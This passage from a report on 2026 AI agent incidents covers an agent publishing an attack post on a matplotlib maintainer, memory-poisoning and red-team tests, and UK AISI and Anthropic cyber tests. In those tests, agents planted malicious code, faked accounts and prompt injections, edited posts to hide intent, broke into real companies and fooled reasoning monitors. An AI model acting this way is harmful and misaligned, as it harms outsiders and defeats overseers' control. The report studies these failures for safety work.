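The same month, an agent harmed someone who had nothing to do with running it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. He rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun that was intended to give a small gain in speed. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and that he had reserved this task to help beginners learn.

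The agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh, then linked to it in the public discussion of the code. In a blog entry from that week, Willison (2026) independently described the submission, the rejection and the link. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair containing quotations attributed to him that an AI had made up. It later retracted the article.

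Nobody was supervising the agent closely. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, and the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces the operator's statement with Shambaugh's analysis. The agent ran on OpenClaw in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had told it to find bugs in scientific software, submit fixes, blog about its work and schedule these tasks itself. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator only told it to act more professionally.

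The agent's SOUL.md file contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Push back when necessary". It also included instructions not to be "an asshole" and not to leak private information. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared. Even a careful test of the original configuration might therefore not have covered the version running when the agent wrote the post.

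Activity records on GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh argues on his blog, The Shamblog, that this is good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. This is weaker evidence about who chose to attack him, since the operator could have sent an instruction at any time. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The operator's account remains unverified.

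The agent kept running for six days after the post. Shambaugh had no way to find its operator until the operator came forward. He then asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. As in the laboratory trial, the virtual machine protected the operator's data but not outsiders such as Shambaugh. Requiring the operator to approve each post could have protected him, but only if the operator had read what the agent wrote.

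### What other agent frameworks enforce

OpenClaw and other agent software leave important safeguards to the owner. *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) audited LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK, three frameworks for building agents. It did not cover OpenClaw. Two raters scored each framework against six requirements, using its documentation, source code and published security studies. To pass a requirement, a framework had to enforce it by default, and none passed any of the six. In the table, "optional" means that a developer can set up at least a partial version.

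| Requirement | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each planned action against a policy before running it | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Limit the tools, settings and number of actions in a session | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Check text before it enters long-term memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Check data whenever it passes between stages | Optional | Absent | Optional |
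| Verify who sent each message between agents | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| Detect abnormal behaviour and contain it | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The memory result is slightly unfair to the OpenAI software, which has no built-in long-term memory to protect. The scores also record only whether a safeguard exists, not how well it works. Hossain and colleagues observe that AutoGPT, the framework designed for the most autonomy, had the fewest safeguards, but three frameworks are too few to establish a general pattern.

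They then tested how much harm a missing memory check could cause. They built a simulated benefits office in LangChain, where an agent decided 40 claims by income and household size. At the eleventh claim, they added a false policy note to the agent's memory, telling it to deny applicants from one region with incomes under $30,000. From then on, the agent wrongly denied every eligible applicant the note targeted, whether it ran on a small open model, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-4o. The researchers put the note in memory themselves, so the test didn't measure how easily an outsider could plant one.

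A second version used five eligibility rules. With GPT-4o-mini, the false note lowered overall accuracy only from 92.5% to 90.0%, but wrongful denials in the targeted region rose from 25.0% to 87.5%. An office that monitored only overall accuracy would probably have missed the attack. A safety case for such an agent needs error rates for each group of people it affects.

Hossain and colleagues also added two simple programs, one that checked text before it entered memory and one that checked each tool request against a list of permitted actions. The tool check blocked all 100 unauthorised requests, which had succeeded without it. The memory check stopped the false note from affecting decisions in every case except GPT-4o-mini under the five rules, where 16.7% of the targeted decisions still changed. Each check took less than a fifth of a millisecond. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker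 could get past the memory check by rephrasing a note, because the check looks for particular wording.

### Harm from ordinary requests

Checking each action separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to email this week's report to the client named in a shared document. The agent may have permission to read the document, look up the contact, export the report and send the email. But if someone has altered the document, the same steps could send a confidential report outside the company.

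Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, built a test at Meta to search for such cases. It covers 30 simulated services with a total of 914 tools. An AI tester first maps which tools make it possible to use others. For example, creating a file makes it possible to share it. The tester then works backwards from a potentially harmful action to find a sequence that leads to it, and writes a harmless request and a starting situation in which an agent could follow that sequence. The agent under test receives the request but is not told what harm the tester is looking for.

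Each model faced 250 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm in 7.6%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 18.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.6% and GLM-5.2 in 31.6%. The tester designed the scenarios to produce harm, so these percentages don't predict how often an agent will fail in ordinary use.

The results also depended heavily on the search method used to find failures. Averaged over the same four models, two earlier methods produced harm in 2.7% and 10.5% of scenarios, compared with 19.2% for the new one. A developer could make an agent look several times safer by choosing a weaker test, so an assurance threshold has to specify the search method as well as the acceptable failure rate. The comparison between models is less certain because Jung and colleagues ran each set-up only once, and because Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models tested, also wrote the scenarios and simulated the services.

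Such results support limiting which kinds of access a personal agent can combine. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, restricts how many risky kinds of access an agent can have at once without human supervision.

### Open agents or mandatory defaults

People who favour open personal agents have good reasons for wanting broad access. Goldman describes a consultant, Bret Greenstein, whose agent emailed a dry cleaner, agreed on a time for his clothes to be collected and used a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup. An agent confined to a sandbox without a network couldn't have done this. OpenClaw is "only useful when it's dangerous", according to Dania Durnas, a security writer quoted on The Shamblog.

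Open software also lets owners choose the model, read the agent's notes and change how the agent works. The notes and passwords can stay on the owner's computer, but anything the agent sends to an outside model leaves it. Outsiders can inspect the code and respond quickly to problems. VentureBeat counted six OpenClaw defence tools from six security teams in 14 days, but three kinds of attack still worked against all six. According to Claw Times, OpenClaw has no central way to update or shut down every installation, so each administrator must install updates separately.

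Hossain and colleagues want frameworks to enforce safeguards by default because optional ones predictably leave gaps in protection, especially among people who aren't security experts. They recommend blocking every tool until someone allows it, checking each action against a policy and refusing untrusted text in memory. Their checks took almost no time, so the main drawbacks would be interruptions and lost features. People who run open-source software can remove a safeguard, so a mandatory default would mostly protect those who leave the settings alone.

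The argument from user control is strongest when the user bears the risk. Yue chose to connect her own inbox, whereas Shambaugh had not agreed to anything. This suggests that defaults should be strictest for actions that affect other people, such as publishing a post or emailing a stranger. Owners could still let an agent sort their own files freely if they kept backups and the harness required confirmation before deleting anything permanently.

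### Why responsibility for assurance is hard to assign

No single party has the information needed for a safety case covering an OpenClaw agent's model, harness and accounts. If one company supplied all three, a regulator could ask it for one. OpenClaw's developers control the harness and its defaults, but they don't know which model, skills and accounts an owner will add. A model provider can test its model and monitor the requests it receives, but it can't see everything on the owner's computer. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so no single provider saw all of the agent's work. If an owner runs an open model at home, the model's developer may see none of it.

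The owner can see the whole configuration but usually can't test it properly. Yue, an AI safety professional, tried her agent on a separate inbox first and still missed the failure. Testing each part well wouldn't have been enough either, because a model's safety also depends on its harness, as Bai and colleagues found.

Shambaugh calls for rules that make operators liable, allow people to trace an agent to its owner and require platforms to enforce both. Such rules would have helped him find the person responsible, and liability might have made the operator more careful. But they would not have produced evidence of safety before the agent started work.

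One way to divide the duty would be to require OpenClaw's developers to provide evidence for the default configuration, and model providers to supply results from testing their models in widely used harnesses. Owners would be responsible for the changes they made, such as opening the control panel to the internet or removing an approval step. Each party could carry out its task, but this division would work poorly for skills, because a skill can change what an agent does as much as a new model can, and its author may be anonymous.

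## A government test with internet access allowed: the UK AI Security Institute, July 2026

Professional testers can also give an agent more access than their evidence supports. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most capable models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI had switched off some of the developers' safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did this without breaking out of the test.

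### The test and its permissions

A *cyber range* is a simulated network that an agent tries to break into. The agent usually has to find a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and works towards it over many steps without help. To compare an existing range with a new one, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, using virtual machines to separate the agents from its other systems.

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that both permissions served the test's purpose, which was to measure the most the models could do. A skilled human attacker would have the open internet, and the agents needed it to download tools. *Cyber classifiers*, the filters that developers add to block dangerous hacking, would have hidden part of a model's ability, and AISI, as a trusted tester, could turn them off. Both choices were common practice. They also had a safety rationale, because a test that underestimates a model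 may lead people to release it with too few protections.

No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's systems. But, as in the Northeastern trial, the virtual machines did not stop the agents from reaching anyone else on the internet.

### The attack on an open-source project

In the most serious run, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 searched the code-hosting site GitHub for words related to its task. It chose a public project unrelated to the test and tried to add malicious code to it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust.

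The agent researched the project's maintainers and created fake accounts to vouch for the code. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced part of AISI's technical report on his blog, quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning in which the agent planned to delay a supporting comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent also emailed the maintainers under invented names and planted prompt injections for their coding assistants.

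A human maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on the alertness of people who had not agreed to take part in the test.

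One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Internet access had let the agent create a shared memory that the testers had not set up. An inventory of an agent's persistent memory should therefore include any website where the agent can post.

### How often agents went out of scope

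AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine affected Mythos 5 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
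| Total | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The share of runs is a better measure than the number of actions because several actions can come from the same run. According to a reader's summary of the technical report, posted under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, seven of the 17 Mythos 5 actions were part of the attack on the open-source project.

Even the shares are imprecise. With 43 runs, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 is roughly 11% to 35%. That range assumes the runs were independent, but some agents reused accounts that others had left behind. If the five other models split their 44 runs evenly, each had about nine. Nine runs without a failure are enough only to support a failure rate below about 28%, so the test can't establish that any one of the five was safer than Mythos 5.

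These rates don't apply to ordinary use. AISI told the agents to break into a network, gave them difficult and sometimes apparently impossible tasks, and turned off the cyber classifiers. Anthropic found that these classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents in its own separate tests. None of these conditions is present when someone asks an agent to sort email. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but it can't be estimated from this test.

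### What AISI thinks went wrong

AISI believes the agents were trying to complete their assigned task. The first cause it gives is persistence: when one route failed, the agent kept looking for others, some of which involved deceiving people. AISI never told an agent to deceive anyone, but it did encourage persistence. According to the reader's summary, the instructions included "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work".

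The tasks were also hard, and in some runs on the more difficult range the agent received, by mistake, instructions meant for the other range. This made the task look impossible without going out of scope. But agents also went out of scope in some runs with the right instructions, so correcting the mistake would not have prevented every case. Mythos 5 did not capture the flag in any run where it went out of scope.

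The third cause was the open internet connection, which AISI allowed so that the agents could download tools. AISI did not expect the agents to use it against people. Limiting the agents to approved download sites would have still let them get tools, with far less risk, but would have made the test less like an attack by a skilled human.

AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes, and had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Later that day AISI disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security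 body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The out-of-scope activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. If the agent had not needed Tor, it might have continued for longer, because posting on GitHub looks much like normal programming work.

Finally, nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against people or not to use social engineering (manipulating people into giving access). AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

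AISI researchers later tested how much a prohibition might have helped. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the compressed summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, then let Mythos 5 continue from there with simulated tools. When they added 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, or that the internet was real, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. An explicit prohibition would probably have prevented most such attacks, and it might work better in the task instructions than in a summary. But a 12% failure rate is far too high for a safeguard meant to protect people outside the test.

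### How far the test design explains the behaviour

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had left the internet open and disabled the classifiers. Schneier, a security technologist, read AISI's published instructions and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. If Willison and Schneier are right, the incident was mainly a failure of test design, and better network controls and clearer rules would fix it.

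The design gave the agents the opportunity, but it doesn't explain why some models were so much more likely to take it. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts, and ran eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it didn't.

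| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
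| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Rates from 0% to 60% on the same challenges are strong evidence that the model mattered as well as the design. The exact figures are less reliable. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently on a real network. Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before finishing, so its rate may be too low. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were being tested for alignment, meaning acting as their developers and users intend, so their low rates could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

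Mythos 5 could also be defended on the grounds that it thought its targets were part of the exercise, since it called them "personas" during the attack. But when the researchers asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often argued poorly. Its most common invalid argument, present in 90% of answers, was that the maintainer must be a planted character because the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. Many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

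They call this motivated reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also lists it as a cause, along with a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task and a failure of operational security. The diagnosis relies heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which may not reveal what drove their behaviour.

In one experiment, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, it answered that an attack would harm a real person. Five of the other six models did the same. An agent's answer about whether a plan is acceptable is therefore weak evidence of whether it will carry out the plan.

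The dispute makes little difference to the remedy for a test on a cyber range, because AISI (2026) accepts that the environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. The dispute matters more for ordinary deployments, where an agent may need to email strangers or post online to be useful, so people have to rely partly on the model to avoid harm.

### Why a new model should trigger a new review

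AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The permission had become a default and carried over to models for which AISI had much less evidence.

The original judgment may have been correct. An older model might have been willing to attack a stranger's project but unable to register an account or write convincing messages. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly held back in the simulations because of practical barriers, which a more capable model might overcome. OpenAI's next two models attempted delivery more often than GPT-5.5 did. If earlier agents did no harm because they lacked the skill, their record provides little reassurance about a more skilled one, even when the network, permissions and instructions stay the same.

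A permission that lapses whenever the model changes would address this problem better than a fixed review date, which could still serve as a backstop for unreported changes. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in June 2026, and the out-of-scope actions began on 25 July. An annual review that spring would have approved internet access before anyone at AISI could consider the new model. Srivastava's expiry dates and component lists for test results could apply to permissions too. AISI's approval for internet access would then have named the models it covered and the assumption that they would not act against outsiders, and using Mythos 5 would have required a new approval.

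Reviewing every permission for every model would be slow, especially for an organisation that tests seven models in one exercise. A short trial on a simulated network could identify the worst cases first. If a model attempts an attack in 60% of independent trials, the chance that it does so at least once in five is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. This figure is optimistic because Järviniemi and colleagues designed their scenarios after they knew what to look for. A failed trial is a good reason to withhold internet access. However, a model might pass only because it recognised the test, so a pass isn't enough to justify granting access without network controls.

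The same applies to a firm whose email assistant can send messages without approval. If the provider replaces the underlying model, the assistant may look the same to the firm. The firm should require approval again until it has repeated its tests with hostile emails, even if the new model is better at the work.

### Changes since the incident

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. It then resumed most of its testing. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. AISI also committed to checking that an agent can solve each task by the intended route.

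The network controls are the most dependable of these changes, because they can block a message to a stranger whatever the agent's reasons for sending it. Monitoring is more vulnerable to the problem Järviniemi and colleagues describe. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept a false claim that the target is simulated, so it also needs to check the agent's actions and their actual destinations.

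AISI and Anthropic planned to have the incident reviewed by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. When AISI published its alignment investigation, it was still sharing the transcripts with METR. The detailed findings so far come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the model.

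## Tests wrongly believed to be offline: Anthropic, 2026

AISI chose to give its agents internet access, but Anthropic believed its own cybersecurity tests were offline and told its agents so in their instructions. A configuration mistake had left the internet connection open, and nobody had noticed. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test, Anthropic searched its test records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

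### Three break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six runs, in three incidents, led to a break-in. Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests for all six, and in each Claude had to find a flag hidden on a fictional network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access but set no limits on where Claude could look. Anthropic had turned off the classifiers and misuse monitoring that come with its released models, for the same reason as AISI, but the models still had their safety training.

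Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the runs. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and when Claude made no progress against its intended target, it found the real company's website. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the site was real and continued. It took passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In one run it also deleted a user's account.

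Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the company to install it. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. A PyPI account required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, so Claude tried to get money to buy a number, then used a disposable email service instead. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter that company's live database.

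The third model was an internal research prototype. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so it looked elsewhere. It tested whether the internet it had reached was real and concluded that it was a replica. It then scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it later recognised that the company was real.

Only this model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own. Anthropic cautioned that three uncontrolled incidents can't support a firm comparison, but found the pattern somewhat encouraging. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

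### What the rate measures

Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006 is 0.0043%, or about one in 23,500. The four Opus 4.7 runs shared a challenge and a victim, and if they are counted as a single case, the rate is about one in 47,000. At AISI, 10 of 122 runs went out of scope, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high as Anthropic's six in 141,006.

Much of that gap probably comes from what each organisation counted. Every AISI run had a working internet connection and a hard task, and AISI counted all out-of-scope actions. Anthropic counted only break-ins, and its total includes every cyber run where it thought internet access was possible, even if Claude had no reason to attack a third party, for example because it captured the flag by the intended route.

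A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which Claude had an open connection and couldn't make progress on its intended target. If 600 runs met both conditions, six break-ins would be a rate of 1%, and if 60 did, the rate would be 10%. The published rate is consistent with either.

### A wider search and a fourth incident

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic discovered another set of runs with internet access that its July search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it an address that clashed with another machine's. The model identified the task as now impossible and tried to end it, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times. It also searched for other ways to continue, got into an outside organisation's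 machine and used a password it found there to gain administrator access. It read one person's private information before using up its token budget.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

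The failure rate fell from one in 23,500 runs to about one in 69 million (seven in 481 million) because Anthropic found one more failure and added a vast number of runs in which such a failure was much less likely. Claude itself had not changed, so the lower rate does not show that it had become safer.

Other testers had begun to check their own records. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This result is encouraging, but it is provisional because Anthropic's own first scan overlooked an incident.

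### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompt had told the models that there was no internet, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. It named two faults in the models: *biased reasoning*, much the same as the motivated reasoning described earlier, and *recklessness*, continuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

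The evidence for biased reasoning comes from comparing Mythos 5 with separate copies of itself that saw each tool result from the PyPI run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly identified such signs in about 1% of its steps during the run. The model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently once it had a plan.

To test for recklessness, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from saved points in the run after editing the text it would read. When they added signs of a real network just before it committed to the attack, the share of restarts in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by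 the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of restarts.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often Opus 4.7 interacted with the site, which went from 69% to 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, mostly to read pages, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A warning that the internet was real would therefore have done little to stop Opus 4.7, which needed to be told that it had no permission.

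The same method cast doubt on the encouraging result from the research prototype. When the researchers restarted it from the moment at which it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of restarts, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck. But when they gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it used the command within four turns every time from the point where its target went down.

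Anthropic also found a likely contributor in its training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. Anthropic released the version without these exercises, which staff had found more usable, and now considers that a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released model.

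Anthropic still thinks that working isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise attributes them to the open connection rather than to any model deciding to break out. But under the revised explanation, the models also misjudged evidence and took reckless actions, so a safety case cannot rely only on closing the connection. Anyone who lets the models reach third parties in another configuration needs evidence about how they behave there.

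Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic itself, and other models graded many of the results. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff.

### Repeating the incidents in simulation

Anthropic next built simulated scenarios to see how often a wider range of models would do similar things. In the first, a model could capture the flag only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. The second used coding and data jobs that a model couldn't finish without leaving its sandbox, and Anthropic counted the attempts to leave.

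| Model | Severe harm in the hacking task | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Mythos 5 clearly behaved worst in the hacking task. Anthropic also calls it the most likely to attempt a sandbox escape, although Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in Anthropic's chart. Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs but never tried to leave its sandbox in the other jobs, so a good result in one scenario is poor evidence about behavior in the other.

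The rates also depend heavily on who builds the test. In the 100 simulated challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues wrote at AISI, Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm and used an automated auditor, an AI system that runs the scenario and tries to draw out bad behaviour. If models had to stay below 5%, for example, both would pass AISI's test and fail Anthropic's.

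Whenever a model caused severe harm in Anthropic's hacking task, it had stated that the environment, or at least the people in it, was fake. The task was a simulation, so the newer models may have been acting on a correct guess, and the results can't show how they would behave if they were wrong.

Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The sandbox results are some evidence against this, because the jobs were ordinary technical work and several models still tried to escape. An impossible task may be enough to trigger the behaviour, and ordinary users set impossible tasks by accident.

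### Tests without safeguards and deployments without isolation

Testers remove some of the model-level safeguards and rely on isolation, whereas people who run the home installations described earlier usually keep whatever safeguards the provider supplies but often have no isolation.

| Configuration | Safety training | Cyber classifiers | Isolated from the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests as planned | Yes | No | Yes |
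| The same tests as they ran | Yes | No | No |
| OpenClaw by default, with a released Claude model | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenClaw by default, with an open model run at home | Varies | No | No |

Either arrangement can be reasonable while its remaining protection works. Anthropic says that testing without the released safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". When the isolation failed, the only protection left was the models' judgement. An owner who runs an open model on a default OpenClaw installation lacks both safeguards and isolation from the start, although that owner is much less likely to ask the model to break into something.

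In September, Anthropic ran its released safeguards over the transcripts of the three July incidents to see what they would have stopped. Its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic gave the classifiers only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and one flag can end a session.

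The early reaction also shows why testers can't leave the classifiers on, since a classifier that blocks the exercise at the start prevents any measurement. A test needs controls that let an agent attack the right machine but no other. Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to escape a sandbox or use an unexpected internet connection, and it reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. That is a favourable test, because Anthropic already knew what had gone wrong when it built the monitors.

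Another released safeguard, the auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, checks each proposed action before it runs. Auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, and Anthropic thinks these denials would have stopped both attacks. It would have denied only 7% of the research prototype's actions, possibly because auto mode is instructed to allow legitimate hacking exercises.

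A monitor that Anthropic uses to review transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it too accepted Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Monitors often read an agent's reasoning because it can reveal a bad intention, but in this case the reasoning made one harder to detect.

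These safeguards offer less protection against the accidents described in earlier sections. Cyber classifiers detect hacking, and neither the deletion of Yue's emails nor the post attacking Shambaugh involved any.

### New requirements for outside testers

On 31 August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices don't apply to customers using a model with its safeguards in place. Switching off a safeguard therefore works as an assurance threshold, because it triggers stricter requirements for the rest of the configuration.

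By default, a cyber test must run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for flaws in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. Irregular's tests failed at the first step. Anyone who had tried to load a public website from inside the test machines could have discovered the open connection.

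Testers must also confirm that each challenge is solvable. Agents that can't complete a task tend to look for other ways to do it, as the research prototype and the early Opus 4.6 did. But both started with a working target and lost it during the run, so checking beforehand would not have been enough. A reliable way to give up would help, judging by how the prototype responded when it had one.

The prompt has to state which targets and actions are in scope and express limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone misconfigures the network. In that case, a statement like "You do not have internet access" would be false and would give the model a reason to treat any website it reaches as fake.

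Instructions can become less effective during a long run. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before its next action, it stopped in 90% of restarts. With three turns between the reminder and the action, it stopped in 40%. These restarts began close to its harmful actions, so a rule given at the outset might work better. But each incident lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so having the harness repeat the rule regularly would be safer than giving it once.

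Testers must use a monitor that checks the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the permitted scope while the test runs. If the agent leaves that scope, the monitor must alert a person and end the run.

Some tests still need the internet. For those, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This is stricter than AISI's practice in July.

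### The false police tip and the end of live access

The August practices concentrated on hacking tests, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes problems that also arose outside them. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on which pages they could fetch. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the incidents much less severe than the earlier break-ins, with minimal real-world effects.

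The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers. The model was told to visit random web pages, invent an example task for each and carry it out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia that included a police tip form. It submitted a false tip that included the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page gave no description of a suspect.

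Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A person would probably understand that a false witness statement could do damage, but a harness that blocked all submissions would not have depended on the model understanding this.

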